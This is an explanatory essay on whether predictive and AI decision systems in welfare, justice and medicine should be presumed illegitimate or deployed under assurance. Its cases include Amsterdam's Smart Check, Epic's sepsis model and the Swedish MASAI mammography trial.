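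- Some systems are badly engineered. Idaho built a formula to set support for people with developmental disabilities after discarding two thirds of its records because of errors and data that made no sense.
- Some fail after launch. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches.
- Some never did what the seller said. The start-up ScaleFactor advertised software that could replace accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

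These cases come from a collection of failures, so they can't show what share of AI systems fail. Models have also become far more capable since 2022, which should help with some of the engineering failures but not with the impossible tasks, since even a better model can't be trained on crimes that nobody recorded.

The argument is strongest when it holds that a city should ask whether a system works before weighing its benefits against its harms, because a system that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later. A system like that can be rejected without a theory of fairness, and it is usually easier to measure whether a system works than to agree on whether it is just.

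### Predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the presumptive objection. The paper coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict future outcomes, which people then use to make decisions about individuals. A college practises predictive optimization if it admits applicants because a model predicts they will get good grades. A fixed test-score cut-off does not qualify because it uses no machine learning, and neither does a model trained to imitate the college's admissions officers, because it copies past judgements instead of predicting what will happen.

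Wang and colleagues read 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the New York Times's top 100 search results for "algorithm", and found 47 possible examples. From these they chose eight that were still in use, well documented, widespread and important in people's lives. The eight cover pretrial risk, child maltreatment, job performance, school dropout, creditworthiness, suicide, medical risk and life insurance. They then checked each system for seven flaws, which they illustrate with these and other tools:

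1. A good prediction can lead to a bad decision. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra teaching won't help if the student is moving to another city. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a higher bail amount makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.
2. Developers predict what they can measure, which may not be what they care about. The health company Optum's tool ImpactPro picks patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. People with poor access to doctors cost little even when they are very ill.
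3. The training data differ from the people whom the system judges. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detain too many people.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had access to 137 facts about each person. A formula with two facts did about as well, and so did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.
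5. Error rates differ between groups, and no adjustment to the algorithm removes every difference. Oregon withdrew a tool for screening families after critics found racial bias in a similar one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.
6. People often cannot contest the result, and a proper appeals process would use up much of the money that the system saves. With the help of an algorithm, the Dutch government wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, in many cases on incorrect data that the parents could not get corrected.
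7. People change their behaviour to suit the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. One proposed score would have given kidneys to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had an advantage, and therefore less reason to look after them.

Wang and colleagues found at least some evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that a developer who wants to use it should first answer each objection, for which they wrote 27 questions. They would require more justification from governments than from companies. They would also require more for systems that impose burdens, such as detention, than for those that offer opportunities, so a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday would need little.

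The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Wang and colleagues assessed eight systems for seven flaws, and marked the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for the life insurance tool. They attribute this partly to developers' secrecy, which can fairly count against developers if they carry the burden of proof. Still, the sample may be skewed, because news searches tend to find systems that have already caused trouble.

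Wang and colleagues hold that the flaws are inherent and that no technical fix removes them. If that were strictly true, no developer could meet the burden, and the presumption would amount to a ban. They avoid this by allowing that some uses may differ from the eight, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative also does serious harm. The alternatives they suggest include published rules and a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. But if alternatives count, human decision-makers have to be examined too, and several of the flaws apply to them. For example, a caseworker also learns from an unrepresentative set of cases, and applicants can learn what to tell her.

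Recent research is evidence of the fourth flaw in particular. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 facts about American 15-year-olds and their families. They used more than 15,000 pieces of information from the years between birth and age nine, and trained thousands of models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is what a forecast scores by giving everybody the average. The elaborate models improved on a formula with a single fact by a median of only 0.01. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income, with an R² of 0.53.

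The study used data on about 2,100 families to predict outcomes six years ahead. Public agencies often have records on many more people and predict only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier. The result makes it unreasonable to assume that their tools work, but because of these differences it doesn't prove that they fail.

### The Epic sepsis model

Wang and colleagues also cite a tool that warned hospital staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, an American company that makes patient-record software, sold the tool, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

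Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by outside researchers, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026), the tool caught 33% of sepsis cases in that study, and 12% of its alerts were right. About 70 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, so the tool would have caught 23 of those cases, missed 47, and raised a false alarm in about 170 other stays.

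University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes an author of the study as accepting Epic's analysis but rejecting its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. Part of the gap between claimed and measured accuracy therefore comes from what Epic chose to predict. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) reports a combined result of 0.65 from three studies. A hospital could not know where in that range it fell without testing the tool on its own patients.

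Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, higher than the old version's at every site. A presumptive objector asks for this kind of proof, and it suggests that at least some failures can be fixed. But 731 hospitals were already using the new version at the time of the analysis, and more than 100 health organisations were still using the old one.

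The new version also has limits that the AUC doesn't show. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's could get very different results. Wong and colleagues also measured only the tool's predictions, although hospitals buy it to help patients survive.

### Formulas and experts

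Defenders of predictive models reply that the people who would otherwise make the predictions are also imperfect. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared experts with simple statistical rules given the same information, and concluded that the rules never predict worse.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) revisits a study from the 1920s in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by giving them one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points. Burgess also compared his score with two prison psychiatrists on a sample of 1,000 men, and it did at least as well as the better psychiatrist at predicting both success and failure. When the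 score marked a man as safe, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it marked a man as likely to fail, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%.

Later reviews had similar results. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons between a rule and an expert. The rule was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in fewer than 6%. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 comparisons and found the expert ahead in 10%.

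Many of these rules were very simple, so the findings are stronger evidence for consistent rules than for complicated models. A welfare office could accept all of Meehl's evidence and publish a short points list that any applicant can check. Wang and colleagues note that well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand often perform as well as machine learning.

In the best-known modern study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on several years of arrests in New York City to predict which defendants would fail to return to court if a judge released them before trial. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done, so the researchers compared judges, who are assigned cases more or less at random but differ in how many people they release. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the model choose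 which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would, and compared the results. In their simulations, the model could cut misconduct before trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without more misconduct. Anyone who accepts detention for predicted offences has to take these results seriously, though people who reject it will object to both the judge and the model. But the results come from a simulation, and real judges often overrule such tools.

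Recht thinks the formula wins almost by definition. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 30 of them will miss their court date. A forecaster who can use only the record must give all of them the same probability, *p*. A common score for forecasts is squared error, which here averages 0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*². This is smallest when *p* is 0.3, the actual rate in the group. The best forecast is therefore the rate among similar past cases, if the future resembles the past.

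An expert can beat a forecast based on counting past cases only by knowing something that isn't in the record. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema nine Fridays out of ten but has just broken a leg. He accepted that experts notice such things, but said we should count how often they are right when they claim an exception. Recht accepts this reasoning but stresses that it applies only when the question has a few possible answers, a machine can read the data, and we judge the forecaster on average results. He warns that formulas become less accurate as populations change, and that people care more about their own case than about the average.

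The two sides also assume different things about what the decision is for. Meehl and Kleinberg take the goal as settled. If a court only wants to jail the people who would otherwise not come back, a better forecast makes a better decision. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg and others compared such choices to deciding whether to take an umbrella, which depends on a forecast but doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem like this. A court could help defendants get to their hearings, and a ranking by risk doesn't show whether that would work better than jail. They also think officials often haven't agreed on a goal, and that choosing what to predict sets one without a debate.

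The same dispute arises over aid. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues that compares giving aid to individuals chosen by prediction with giving it to whole units, such as schools or neighbourhoods. In the model, choosing individuals works better only when the units are fairly equal and the budget is large. Where need is concentrated in a few poor districts, a city may do better by helping everyone there.

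### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a system called Smart Check in 2019, and few developers have tried as hard to meet objections in advance. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained the model and its results, and reported their joint investigation in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

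In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each new welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people but find more errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

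The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see which facts raised a score, though this may not help them judge better. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether officials would label an application "investigation-worthy". It falls just outside the definition of predictive optimization because it reproduced past judgements rather than forecasting a future event. It is still closely related, since it used machine learning to decide whom to investigate, and most of the seven flaws can affect it. It could also reproduce the officials' prejudices, and the city admitted that their labels were open to interpretation.

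The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, 15 people who represent benefit recipients, objected. The council persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 it still asked for the experiment to end, arguing that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent and that the system was disproportionate. Benefit recipients generally seem to share this opposition. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that even a right of appeal only slightly increases their trust in such systems, and that they still fundamentally reject them.

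In the first test, investigators re-examined applications from April 2021 to March 2022 that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was 30% more likely to flag people wrongly if they lacked Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely if their nationality was non-Western. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few developers do. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

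The developers then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whom officials had labelled worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom officials had cleared, and less to the opposite cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign nationality and suspicion, and the gap almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The City of Amsterdam declared in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national algorithm register, that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and could pick out applications better than a staff member.

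The live pilot in 2023 contradicted both claims. The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city shelved the project in autumn 2024.) The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

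### Why no model could have been equal on every measure

Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model, before the reweighting. Per 1,000 applicants in each group, they work out as follows:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 (34.58%) | 530 (53.04%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Needed no investigation | 530 | 403 |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged ÷ flagged) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
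| False positive rate (wrongly flagged ÷ needed no investigation) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants as measured by its false discovery rate, because flags on them were more often wrong. It was also biased against non-Dutch applicants as measured by its false positive rate, because those whose papers were in order were much more likely than their Dutch counterparts to be investigated.

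They conflict because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of applications that officials labelled investigation-worthy. The table implies 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Call the base rate *b*, the false discovery rate *d*, and the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model catches *s*. The false positive rate then always equals

*b*/(1 − *b*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *s*.

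Suppose engineers made the model as reliable and thorough for Dutch applicants as it is for non-Dutch applicants, with a third of flags mistaken and 59% of investigation-worthy applications caught. The first factor would still be 0.89 for Dutch and 1.48 for non-Dutch people, so the false positive rates would be 26% and 44%. To lower the non-Dutch rate to 26% while keeping flags equally reliable, the model would have to catch only 35% of the investigation-worthy non-Dutch applications. Reliability, thoroughness and false positive rates can't all be equal across the two groups unless the base rates are the same or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

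The city chose instead to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. That share was 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants. Officials argued that equalising it spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly, which is a reasonable aim. But if both shares had been 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate.

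This arithmetic holds for anyone who sorts people imperfectly, so it is no argument for caseworkers. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, and Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, complained that the council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to launch. The base rates are also uncertain, and they could be wrong in a way that no calculation from these figures would reveal. If officials were quicker to label a foreigner's application investigation-worthy, the 60% is too high, and some of the people counted in the table as rightly flagged were innocent.

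### Which faults Amsterdam could have fixed

The model flagged too many applicants because more than half of the applications in its training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A cut-off of 0.56 was therefore too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this by raising the cut-off, though a higher one also lets more faulty applications through.

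Nobody has explained the reversed bias. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones. Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the 800 men. A rate 22% higher would mean about 146 of the 800 women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one pilot in twelve. The comparison between the model and caseworkers is also uncertain, because accounts disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot.

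A longer trial could have separated these explanations, but it would have done less to answer an objection from Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally. He warned that a model that is fair to migrants and to women may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each subdivision contains fewer people, so each test gets weaker as the number of groups to test grows. The reweighting widened a gap against full-time parents, a group the city's bias analysis had not covered.

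The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but conceded that the city could not definitely say it wasn't discriminating. For someone who puts the burden of proof on the developer, that is enough reason not to use the model. They would see the pilot as an example of the rule working, because the city tested its claims on real cases, found them unproven and stopped.

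The city then went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Only the new system had been required to prove that it worked. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

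## The case for deployment under careful assurance

People who favour deployment under assurance argue that anyone who rejects a system is choosing to keep the existing process, and should defend that choice too. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, for example, its caseworkers continued to choose whom to investigate, with biases that the city had measured but not corrected.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general case against a strong precautionary principle, under which nobody may take a step that could do serious harm until they have shown it to be safe. He argued that every option, including doing nothing, usually carries serious risks, so applying the principle consistently would rule them all out. In practice, people apply it to the new option and overlook the risks they are used to.

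Medicine already carries large risks without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. If an AI tool prevented one in a hundred of these errors, each year of delay would leave about 8,000 more people dead or permanently disabled. Nobody could identify these people, but a patient harmed by the tool could be identified and might sue. Regulators therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad tool than refusing a good one.

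On this view, an AI system should be compared with the human baseline, meaning how well people do the task now, on an ordinary working day. Supporters of driverless cars make the same argument by citing the number of people human drivers kill. The comparison can also count against a system, since software that is right 95% of the time is a poor replacement for staff who are right 97% of the time.

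Reducing total harm doesn't fully justify deploying a system, because its errors may harm different people. Seat belts kill a few drivers who would have survived without them, but hardly anyone thinks those drivers were wronged, since nobody could tell in advance who they would be. It is harder to defend a diagnostic tool that saves more patients than doctors do but misses more tumours in Black women. A careful defender of deployment would compare results for each group as well as overall.

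### Why buyers want certificates

A hospital can easily check the price of diagnostic software, but not whether the software misses more tumours in older patients, because that pattern appears only over thousands of scans. It also can't see how thoroughly the maker tested the product. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses "credence attribute" for a quality that emerges only from many observations, and "Potemkin attribute" for one that only insiders can observe.

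When buyers can't judge quality, the whole market suffers, as the economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 using used cars as his example. If hospitals can't tell careful AI makers from careless ones, they will pay both the same price. The careful maker has spent more on testing, so it earns less, and it eventually cuts the testing or leaves the market. A credible certificate lets the careful maker charge for its testing. The assessor can collect data that no single hospital has and inspect records that the maker wouldn't show a customer.

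Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. Assessors may certify products that don't meet the criteria, or the criteria may not serve their purpose. For example, a rule that requires makers to use a particular dataset can keep them from switching to a better one. They recommend that independent assessors gather their own evidence and repeat the assessment over time, and that failing it should have serious consequences for the maker. They also cite studies in which companies with ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management, performed better environmentally. Cleaner companies may be more likely to apply, so this is only moderate evidence that the certificate improved companies' behaviour.

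The argument works best when the buyer suffers from a bad product. A hospital that misses tumours gets sued and loses patients to other hospitals, but a city that wrongly accuses welfare applicants doesn't lose them, because they can't apply to another city instead. A certificate helps those applicants only if the city has some other reason to care about it, such as pressure from courts or voters.

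### The assurance process

Suppose two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) in a regional screening programme, and the programme can't hire enough of them. A company offers software that scores each mammogram for risk. The programme would send low-scoring images to one radiologist and the others to two. A careful assurance process would go roughly like this:

1. Define the use and its limits. The software will score images of women aged 40 to 74 without symptoms, taken on four named models of scanner. Everyone else still gets two radiologists.
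2. List the hazards. Engineers, radiologists and patients work out what could go wrong and how. The software might score a tumour as low risk, attach a score to the wrong woman's file, or start behaving differently after a scanner update.
3. Set the acceptable level of risk before testing, because people who have already seen the results will be tempted to call them good enough. The programme decides that cancers which surface between screenings may rise by no more than 20%. It needs some margin, since no trial can prove that two procedures are exactly equal.
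4. Build the safety case, which sets out why the evidence supports using the system.
5. Release the software in stages. It first scores images without anyone acting on the scores, then goes live in two clinics, then everywhere.
6. Monitor the results, and investigate when they change.
7. Withdraw the software if it crosses a limit that the programme wrote down beforehand. Someone needs the authority to do this without the maker's consent.

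Releasing a system in stages can reveal faults that tests on old data miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where it found more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. If the NHS had gone straight from the first test to routine use, it would have discovered this problem when the system was already affecting patients' care.

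### A safety case for a mammogram reader

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for Britain's defence research laboratory, build a case from claims about the system, facts that serve as evidence, and arguments explaining why the evidence supports the claims. The claim "The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support, so the writer breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

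They also look for defeaters, meaning reasons why the case could fail. The screening programme's main claim is that the new procedure will keep cancers between screenings within the 20% margin. A short version of its case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers rarely get low scores | Scores for 50,000 past images with known outcomes | The programme has since replaced half its scanners | Score current images for three months before going live |
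| A radiologist reading alone finds most of the cancers that do get low scores | A randomised trial elsewhere | After months of finding nothing, radiologists may stop looking closely | Give a random 5% of these images to a second radiologist and count what the first one missed |
| Staff will notice if results get worse | Monthly detection figures | Missed cancers can take two years to surface | Also watch for sudden changes in the share of high scores |
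| The programme can return to double reading | A rehearsal in one clinic | It may have let the extra radiologists go | Keep enough of them under contract |

The argument is that the software can cause a missed cancer only if it gives the image a low score and the lone radiologist then misses the cancer too. The first two claims cover that hazard at launch, and the other two limit the damage if either stops being true. Bloomfield and colleagues would ask the programme to justify this reasoning separately, in what they call a side claim. The reasoning is open to challenge because, if the software also marks suspicious spots, a misplaced mark might draw both radiologists' attention away from a real tumour in a high-scoring image, and none of the four claims covers that.

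All the defeaters in the table are what Bloomfield and colleagues call undercutting defeaters, which give reasons to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. If tests showed that the software gave low scores to a third of the cancers in women with dense breasts, more paperwork would not fix the problem. The programme would have to change the software or have two readers examine the images of all those women.

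A company that writes its own safety case has little incentive to look for reasons to doubt it. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that developers build the case, a government body or accredited third party checks it, and a registry keeps the verified versions for oversight bodies to compare. They also explain why this method, which came from aviation and nuclear power, is hard to apply to AI. Engineers design a reactor to a specification, but AI developers discover much of what a large model can do only after training it. A supplier may also change the model without telling the organisation that relies on it. Where there is no agreed right answer, developers often settle for showing that the system is no worse than current practice, even though nobody may have checked how well current practice works.

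An AI mammogram reader avoids most of these problems. It does one task, the hospital can insist on a fixed version, and biopsies and cancer registries eventually show who had cancer. Safety cases for general-purpose frontier models have none of these advantages.

### How much risk is acceptable

Lawyers disagree about how to choose a margin like the 20% in the example. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that nobody could follow this rule, because a provider can always add one more precaution.

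In 2010 the European Commission objected to a medical device standard that let makers weigh the cost of reducing a risk, and the standards body then ruled out considering costs in Europe. The industry group for device certifiers reported that it had become unclear when to stop reducing risk. One consultancy advised clients who wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document, so regulators could no longer see how makers who followed that advice weighed money against safety.

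Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonable risk, borrowed from the law of negligence. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and any loss of usefulness. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the core of this standard as a formula. A person should take a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is its cost, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss.

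Suppose a second reading of a low-scoring mammogram costs €5 and finds one extra cancer in every 20,000 images, or €100,000 per extra cancer. A screening programme that must reduce risk as far as possible has to keep the second reading. One that must act reasonably could instead spend the money on reaching women who never answer their invitations, if that would find more cancers. Precautions can also make a useful activity worse, as a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would do to driving.

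One objection is that somebody has to decide what a missed cancer is worth, and a company that pays for precautions will be tempted to choose a low figure. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept this, and want regulators and the people affected to take part in the judgement. The judgement is harder when the harm is a month of unjust suspicion, which has no accepted price. But weighing risk against benefit can also lead to refusing deployment, because a maker may have reduced a risk as far as anyone can and still be left with more than the benefit justifies.

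The final Act dropped "as far as possible". The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Legal scholars disagree about whether this allows providers to weigh costs. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann thinks it does, and that providers may stop when the cost of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Teichmann also notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as discrimination.

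The technical standards may not set a limit on risk either. A draft European standard from June 2026 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the level, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards institute DIN's entry for the draft. Under such a standard, a city that built its own welfare model would decide how many honest applicants it may wrongly accuse and then assess itself against that figure.

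### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for this position comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

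The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the final results. The detection figures below come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises.

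| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44.2% fewer readings. If a share *d* of images still gets two readings and the rest get one, the total falls by (1 − *d*)/2, so a 44.2% drop implies that about 12% of images went to two radiologists.

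The study reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* met its goal of showing that AI would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. The article also reports "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 with AI against 93 without, but that gap could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or from about 62 fewer to 32 more per 100,000 women, with a best estimate of 21 fewer.

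The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected plus interval, that were found at screening, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement came from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening. If all of those would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000, but they fell by only 0.2. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced later or never. Finding a slow cancer early may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have troubled her is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment.

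One reason for optimism is that the gain in sensitivity appeared for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which doctors more often suspect of being harmless. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thought the extra cancers suggested a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

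The trial also tested only one version of one product in one country. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which the trial used, with the newer 2.1 on Norwegian images. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed, at 44.5% against 45.0%. A programme that installs the update can't assume it will get the trial's results, though it has no particular reason to expect worse ones.

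Despite these limits, MASAI compared the new procedure with the human baseline in randomly assigned women and found it at least about as safe, with far less work. People who would refuse every system until its makers prove it safe can also cite the trial, because it provides that kind of proof. The two sides disagree about whether to deploy a system before trial results arrive. If the detection figures hold elsewhere, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers in each year it spent waiting for a trial. But if it adopted a worse product during that time, it would miss cancers that its radiologists used to catch.

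### An AI stethoscope in British surgeries

Accurate software can still fail to help anyone. Eko Health makes a stethoscope whose software checks for signs of heart failure, irregular heartbeat and valve disease, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared its algorithms for these purposes. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested the device in 205 British general practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. In the trial, 96 randomly chosen practices received the stethoscope and training, while the other 109 carried on as usual.

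After 12 months, the practices with the stethoscope had detected heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), which is no detectable difference. Doctors had used the device for only 12,725 examinations, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* attributes the result mainly to doctors not using it consistently.

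The company's announcement, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), instead emphasised that detection of heart failure was 2.3 times higher among patients examined with the device. But doctors chose those patients, and presumably used the stethoscope when they already suspected a problem. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that. The device may well work when doctors use it, but a health service that bought it for every practice because of its accuracy would have wasted most of the money.

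### Clearances and recalls in the United States

Most medical AI has reached American patients with much less evidence than either of these trials provides. Nearly all of it goes through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. Their count probably misses some studies, because they took the registrations from the FDA's summaries, and researchers often run trials after a device is cleared.

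Recalls are a rough test of whether this lack of evidence matters. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 cleared devices had been recalled, in 182 events. About 43% of these events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance. The paper suggests temporary clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

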